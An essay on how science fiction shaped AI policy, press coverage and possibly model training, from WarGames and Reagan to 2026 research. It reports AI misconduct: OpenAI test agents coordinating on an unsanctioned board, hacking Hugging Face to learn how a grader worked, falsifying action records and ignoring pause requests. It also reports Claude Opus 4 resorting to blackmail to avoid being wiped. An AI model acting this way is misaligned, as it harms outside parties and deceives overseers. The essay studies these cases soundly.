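Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. As Kaplan recounts in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), he met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress the next Wednesday to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his notes and told them the film's plot, while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

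People now remember *WarGames* as a warning about AI, but it shows two dangers, a teenager who gets into a military computer and a computer that can't tell a game from a war. The film led to the Reagan White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which is about foreign states, terrorists and criminals who intercept messages or get into computers without permission. The policy contains no measures against a computer that acts on its own.

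The break-in is realistic because the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had asked Willis Ware whether it could happen. Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that skilled outsiders could get into a shared network, and he had helped to design software for the real air defence computer. He told the writers that officers were supposed to keep that computer closed to outsiders, but some left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. His warning had made little impression on policymakers, but it finally reached the president through the film.

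Kaplan credits the film with leading to the first national policy on the subject. That probably gives it a little too much credit, because in the same directive Reagan told officials to continue programmes they had begun under an earlier one, PD-24. The new directive's main author, Donald Latham, also already thought the computers were exposed. He had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that others could do the same to America. The film mainly affected when the president took an interest.

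The argument that followed was mostly about the NSA's role, not the plot of *WarGames*. Reagan had issued a directive putting the agency in charge of protecting private computers as well as the government's. Jack Brooks, a congressman from Texas, objected to giving a spy agency that role, and Congress passed his bill overriding the directive. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that members of Congress also watched clips from the film at hearings on hacking. The hacking law they passed was later expanded into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

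New America also describes a case in which Reagan hardly consulted his own experts, whereas after *WarGames* he asked somebody who could find out whether the story was true. In March 1983 he had announced a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space, taking some of his wording from a council led by two science fiction writers, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. The government spent billions of dollars on the plan and had very little to show for it.

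### Terminators at the Pentagon

In January 2016 Paul Selva, an air force general and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an audience at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that the world would soon face a "Terminator Conundrum". Garamone reported the talk in *Vice Chairman* for the military's own news service. Selva asked what happens when a machine that can kill is also run by AI. According to the Washington Free Beacon, he then asked how anyone would know what was in a vehicle's mind, "presuming for the moment" that people could build a vehicle with one.

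Selva returned to the subject that August, saying that humans would always be part of American decisions in war, as *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'*, he also wanted lawyers to examine which laws and conventions might stop anyone from building fully autonomous weapons, though he expected some countries to break them. These questions about who decides to kill would be just as pressing if the weapons always obeyed.

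The press made General Selva's point sound much more like the film. Garamone (2016) opened his report of the August talk by suggesting that maybe the idea behind the *Terminator* films "isn't so far-fetched", and then summarised the plot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon is worrying about Terminator coming true* attributed that suggestion to "one of the nation's top military officers". It added Selva's estimate that the capability was about a decade away, but the other reports make clear that he was talking about weapons that can decide to kill without a human. A reader of the Monitor's first lines could have concluded that the Pentagon expected an AI like the films' Skynet by 2026.

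Selva bears some of the blame because he chose the nickname. He also thought a crude version of such a weapon already existed. Scharre's slides on autonomous weapons, *The Terminator Dilemma*, quote him as saying that a robotic system able to decide whether to harm an adversary "is here", though "not terribly good". Anyone expecting a robot like the one in the films would have missed it. Editors encouraged that expectation. For instance, Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016) uses a picture of a robot army from *Terminator 3* to illustrate Selva's call for an international debate.

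### "Killer robots"

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in 2013. The campaign wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. It borrows its name from the films, but its main arguments concern machines that work as designed, not machines that revolt. For example, campaigners doubt that a machine could recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender, and they ask whom a court would hold responsible if it shot him.

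The name "killer robots" has annoyed supporters of military AI. In C4ISRNET's video *How the myth of 'killer robots' challenges AI integration*, an expert complains that the Hollywood idea of military AI attacking humanity makes people reluctant to adopt it. Young and Carpenter's experiment suggests that both sides may overestimate the name's effect, since calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to opinion overall. The name may still help a campaign get into the newspapers, which the experiment didn't test.

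"Robot" also suggests a machine that shoots people itself, which leaves out software that only recommends whom to shoot. Lavender, a program the Israeli military has used in Gaza, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. An Associated Press story carried by the radio station WTOP quotes a Reddit user's comment that Skynet has arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender. The military says its analysts use such systems to help identify targets but examine the targets independently. People are responsible whether they check carefully and make the decisions themselves or choose to check carelessly, so the joke about Skynet moves the blame from the officers to the program.

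### Biden's night at the movies

There is much less to the story about Joe Biden than to the one about Reagan. In October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order on AI, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is the Entity, the AI that can fake any voice. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

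Reed's remark doesn't show that the film changed the policy. He also said that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and learned that a few seconds of speech could be enough to clone a voice. The White House had published AI principles in 2022, and it announced safety promises from seven AI companies nine days after the film opened in America, so the work was well under way. The order required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government, but much of it dealt with subjects that the film doesn't cover, such as discrimination and jobs. Historians can trace how Reagan's question led to an answer and a directive, whereas the evidence for the film's influence on Biden is an anecdote from an aide who was publicising the order at the time.

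### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported that people called 22 July "Skynet Day" in their Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*.

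"Skynet Day", 22 July, is the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the agents' attack on Hugging Face, when people were still taking in the news. The attack itself had run from 11 to 13 July. In *Terminator 2*, 29 August is the day Skynet becomes self-aware, so giving the real event a similar date suggests that an AI had become self-aware, which nobody had reported.

Kellman and Bahr were more careful than the label "Skynet" suggests. In the version of their story on WTOP, they write that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand" and explain how the films' plot differs from the news. The Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News reprinted the story as *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* and cut that passage, so the only reassurance is a sentence near the end. Editors who need space are more likely to cut a qualification than the word "Skynet".

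OpenAI and METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, each published a detailed account on 26 August. METR worked with Redwood Research on its account. Their investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' messages and recorded reasoning, much of it with the help of AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without notice. On a forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter complained that OpenAI imposed very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. The complaint has some merit, but both accounts are still much better sources than the July headlines.

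Neither account claims that the agents were conscious, and none of METR's seven questions was about consciousness. Some of the agents' reasoning sounds excited. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found that it could reach other agents. But language models learn from text in which excited people write such things, so the words don't show whether the agent felt anything.

The agents' messages are the closest match to stories such as *Colossus*, in which machines find each other and start to talk. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn something.

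Whether this was a secret pact depends on what "secret" means. OpenAI calls the communication "unauthorized" and METR calls the board "unsanctioned", while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls it a "secret messaging board". "Secret" suggests that the agents were hiding from people, but a team at OpenAI had noticed messages of this kind in late May. The managers who handled a related problem in July didn't understand the messages' significance.

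At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the program they thought would mark their work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This matters for judging their motives, but a false record still misleads the person who reads it later. METR acknowledges that it may have missed more skilful falsifications.

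The agents also did not agree on a common plan against anyone. They got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause. At least one refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. A commenter on the forum asked for its name so that people could honour and remember it, which suggests that even readers of a technical report may want the story to have a hero.

### A test, not a war

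The agents mainly wanted to do well in a test. Each had to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof, but some of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the data without doing the task, then worried that the marking program would catch them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marking worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to their search for solutions, but both accounts describe cheating. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the marking program didn't make the check they feared.

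One set of figures supports this explanation. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. If the agents had been looking for an opportunity to rebel, it would be odd for the agents with impossible tasks to take it so much more often.

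Neither account describes the agents as hostile to humans. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. And even without hostility, the agents did harm when they took over servers and obtained a limited amount of private data from a company that had nothing to do with the test.

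*WarGames* is a better comparison than *The Terminator*, because its computer, like the agents, causes real danger by trying to win a game. The agents were more worrying than that computer in one respect, because many of them noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and that attacking it was probably unauthorised or unethical, but carried on.

The Skynet label also hides what people did. In the films, engineers build a machine that outwits them almost at once. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble, or failed to act on them, before the attack. OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company's timeline ends with staff stopping the test runs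 and doesn't mention any struggle to shut the system down.

OpenAI instead calls the incident a "warning shot". So does one of the outside investigators, who writes in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. The phrase also suggests a story, in which someone fires to warn people and may aim the next shot at them, but the agents weren't warning anybody. Still, it conveys how serious the event was more accurately than "Skynet" does, because it implies that the worst hasn't happened and that people still have time to respond.

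### Do the films help or hurt?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangers from AI and nuclear weapons, would prefer not to be associated with the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. She says people then imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real AI systems have no malevolence. The image misrepresents the institute's argument, which doesn't depend on malice, and gives readers an excuse to laugh at it.

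Other critics think the institute's own warnings are science fiction. In March 2023 it published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. This is close to Hermann's complaint that killer robots distract people from predictive policing.

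In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that one fear crowds out another by showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This seriously weakens the critics' claim, at least for public opinion. Legislatures are different because they have limited time for debate, and a committee that spends a month on extinction has less time for policing.

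Fear fed by films might also lead to bad laws that are hard to repeal, since people tend to keep a ban once they have it. In the best-documented case, however, Congress overrode the main part of Reagan's directive within a few years, and computers did need better protection. This is only one case, and historians are more likely to write about a film that prompted a policy than about one that made a sensible policy look silly.

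The films can help people say what they mean. In the NPR discussion of films about killer AI, Geoff Brumfiel uses *Ex Machina* to explain what unsettles him about the Hugging Face attack. He says that at the end of the film you realise you never knew what Ava was thinking, and that he had the same feeling when he read the agents' strange messages. He isn't predicting that robots will attack people. James Cameron, who made the first two *Terminator* films, has used his own work similarly. He said in 2023 that the greatest danger is AI in weapons because "you have no ability to de-escalate", a specific claim about speed that military experts could dispute.

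A good way to judge such comparisons is to restate them without the film. Reagan's question about break-ins still makes sense, and so does Cameron's worry about speed. "Skynet Day" is then just the day after a company admitted that its AI agents had attacked another company to find out how a test worked. This description is less exciting, but it draws attention to impossible tasks and missed warnings, which people can do something about.

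Some people would rather change the stories than stop using them. The US Marines have used science fiction to imagine future wars, according to New America, and the Army Cyber Institute has turned possible threats into graphic novels. The Future of Life Institute, which wants more hopeful stories, has run a competition for teams to imagine worlds where people live well with AI, and helped set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Javorsky says, and she thinks the same is true of good futures.

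Hopeful stories could mislead people too, and a script that wins a prize for showing AI as fair is no better evidence than a film that shows it as murderous. But hopeful stories may reduce the imagination gap that Vicsek and Pinter found among their students. These stories also have to hold an audience, which is harder when everything is going well. The plot of one winning script begins with a murder, although the story is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally.

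## Rebellion stories as training text for AI systems

Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including plot summaries of *The Terminator* and arguments about Skynet. If a model learns from this text how an AI behaves, stories about treacherous machines could help make it treacherous. Turner (2025) named this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* and urged companies to test for it. He has also called it "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

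### From a story to a behaviour

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. To do this, it has to learn what usually happens in the texts people write, including that an AI in a story usually resists when engineers are about to switch it off. A company then tells the model that it is an AI assistant. The model now predicts what an AI would do next, and its output may control a real program. It could therefore resist being switched off, as the AIs in the stories do, without being conscious or resenting anyone.

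Sydney was the codename of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and people wrote a great deal about its odd behaviour. For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), researchers gave twelve models only the instruction "You are Sydney", then had them write fables. The instruction doesn't describe Sydney, so a model that sounds like Sydney must have learned to do so from its training text.

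The least certain part of this argument is that a model which learns to expect AIs to rebel will behave that way itself. A model also learns from crime novels how murderers behave, but it doesn't usually answer a question about cooking as a murderer would. After pretraining, companies train it further with examples and rewards that favour helpful answers.

### Asking a model to decide for HAL

One way to look for imitation is to give a model the decisions that fictional machines faced. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list 824 films, series, novels and science books in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical choice. For each important moment, the language model then wrote a question from the machine's point of view, the choice the machine made and several alternatives. The question about HAL, for example, is what to do when one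 astronaut is dead and another wants to come back in. This produced 9,056 questions, and people judged the answers to 51 of them.

The fictional machines' choices matched human judgement 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.4 per cent for a current model. The model reached 95.8 per cent when its instructions included a list of rules, similar to Asimov's Three Laws, that a language model had derived from the stories. One rule derived from *R.U.R.* forbids starting violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", an exception that could be used to justify an attack like Skynet's.

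The 21.2 per cent figure is based on a language model's memory of science fiction, which isn't always accurate. In the *Terminator* question, Skynet wants to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues reply that a question can test judgement without matching the script, which is fair. But many of the answers are easy to rank, and a model that picks the kind one in a test might still act differently when it controls real equipment.

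When the model was given a prompt meant to make it misbehave, and no rules, its score fell from 79.4 to 23.3 per cent, close to the fictional machines' score. The model could evidently behave well or badly, and its instructions affected which it did.

### Adding good and bad AIs to the training text

A discussion of Turner's essay raised the idea of a more direct test, mixing alarming text about AI into a model's pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading commercial systems. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same kind of text with most mentions of AI removed. Others got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent added documents in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

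Each model then answered questions that placed it in a situation as an AI and offered two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The score is the share of bad choices, averaged over eight versions of each question that varied the wording and the order of the answers. The table gives the scores on 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. "Later training" means training on example conversations and preferred answers. After this training, the models also received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

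| Text used in pretraining | Bad choices before later training | Bad choices after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AIs added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Adding text about well-behaved AIs cut bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training helped the ordinary model but not this one, so the gap between them narrowed from 36 points to 25. About

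25 / 36 ≈ 69 per cent

of the benefit therefore survived. It wasn't limited to situations that the added documents described, either. On 1,503 questions based on a textbook, for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents, bad choices fell from 40 to 6 per cent before later training.

The harm from text about misbehaving AIs is less clear. When such text was present throughout pretraining, it raised the rate of bad choices only from 45 to 51 per cent and made no difference on the textbook questions. After later training, the model trained on it did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. But when they added a smaller amount of the same material at the end of pretraining, the rate rose to 74 per cent and stayed above the ordinary model's level after later training. Timing evidently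 matters a great deal, and nobody has a good explanation for why.

The starting figure of 45 per cent is also less alarming than it looks. A model that chose at random would score 50, as would one that always picked the first answer, because each question appeared with its answers in both orders. The ordinary model was the most inclined to favour an answer for its position, so its score may partly reflect guessing rather than a tendency to predict that AIs will be treacherous. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model on each mixture, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

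### Was it the fiction?

Tice and colleagues' main experiment can't isolate the effect of science fiction on a model, because it also added and removed other kinds of text. Language models wrote nearly fifteen million of the added documents, in the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots. The filter used to remove documents dropped any that named HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that named OpenAI or used the term "large language model". It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, including an article about a university discussion of military ethics.

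Tice and colleagues tested fiction about well-behaved machines in a separate experiment. They used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal artificial companion. Training on these novels reduced bad choices far less than training on the targeted documents did. Most of a novel's text is about other characters and scenery, and Huck's companion rarely has to decide whether to deceive its developers. They did not train a model on stories like *The Terminator* alone, so the experiment does not show how much harm such stories do.

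### Anthropic blames science fiction

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, linked its models' misbehaviour to fiction. It had tested Claude in invented situations. In one, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs of one such test. Silicon Canals points out that this figure comes from a constructed scenario, not ordinary use.

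In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". The press put this explanation in headlines, including Leistner's (2026) *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Anthropic encouraged this reading by attributing the problem mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*.

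But Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat, whereas in the test Claude acted on its own with tools such as email. They think that Claude, without relevant training, treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. If they are right, Claude learned the behaviour from fiction, but Anthropic could have prevented it by including this kind of task in the safety training.

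In a test about sabotaging cancer research, a model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI. Models trained on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably misbehaved less, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

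Neither result shows that science fiction taught the model to blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues almost eliminated the bad behaviour with a very different remedy, a small set of conversations in which a human faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. To test the claim about fiction, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without the science fiction but with the news and research about AI, which would be expensive.

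AI systems may also learn bad behaviour from human characters. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. In other experiments, models picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones resemble an AI assistant. If so, HAL, who is courteous and competent, might be a worse influence than the Terminator, and a treacherous human secretary might be as bad as either. However, the experiments used stories written for the purpose and added them after pretraining, when a few examples can have a large effect.

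The Next Web (2026) makes the more practical criticism that blackmail does the same harm whether an AI is protecting itself or playing the role of an AI that would. That is true for the victim, but the cause still matters to whoever has to fix the model.

### Rewards may matter more

Critics told the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about AI escaping human control, that such scenarios might cause what they warn about. Tice and colleagues used *AI 2027* as a source for their test questions. The project replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents saying that Claude often cheats made Claude cheat more, but most of the effect disappeared after further training that addressed its behaviour.

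They also cite Claude 4, which they say mostly behaves like a helpful assistant rather than the Terminator. The example is unfortunate because Claude Opus 4 is the model that blackmailed people in Anthropic's test. Both descriptions can be true if a model behaves well in situations its later training covered and falls back on its pretraining in others. A reader made much the same objection to the example in the comments.

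Their argument is stronger for models that companies reward for completing difficult tasks. Such a model may learn to cheat because cheating works, whatever it has read. This explains the behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face better than stories do, because the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test worked. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

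### Filtering the text or adding better stories

Tice and colleagues found that adding text about good behaviour worked better than removing text about bad behaviour. Filtering reduced bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent, and adding documents reduced them to 9 per cent. After later training, doing both was only about two points better than adding documents alone. The added documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns what the harmful action is. A model that had never been trained on text about AI deception would also be little use to researchers who wanted help detecting it. Tice and colleagues still see a case for removing some text, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

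Hopeful stories would give models a detailed picture of AI behaving well, which the Hungarian students lacked. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues used described the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions, which may be why fiction helped more in their experiments than in Tice and colleagues'. They aren't sure which features of the stories matter, and any stories about kind AIs might be enough.

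But the added text could also mislead. Kutasov and colleagues' stories were clearly fictional, while many of Tice and colleagues' documents were written as news or research about events that never happened. A model that learned them as fact might behave better but tell users that AI systems are more trustworthy than they are. In July 2026 Anthropic was still reporting on its *Alignment Science Blog* that, in its case studies, leading models from several developers had sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A company could reduce this risk by labelling invented text as fiction and checking both how the model behaves and what it says about real AI systems.

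People need honest accounts of the danger even more than models do, since people have to decide what companies may build. One commenter on Turner's essay expected others to use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI. Another wanted website owners to keep such discussions away from the programs that collect training text. People could still read the discussions, though no method of blocking those programs is foolproof.

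Asking authors not to write about AI rebellion would achieve very little, because one more essay or novel is a tiny part of what a model trains on. Companies choose their training text, so they can exclude a document without anyone having to refrain from writing it. The AI Futures Project compares relying on authors' silence to getting into a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything people have ever written, then begging people not to mention Death Valley.
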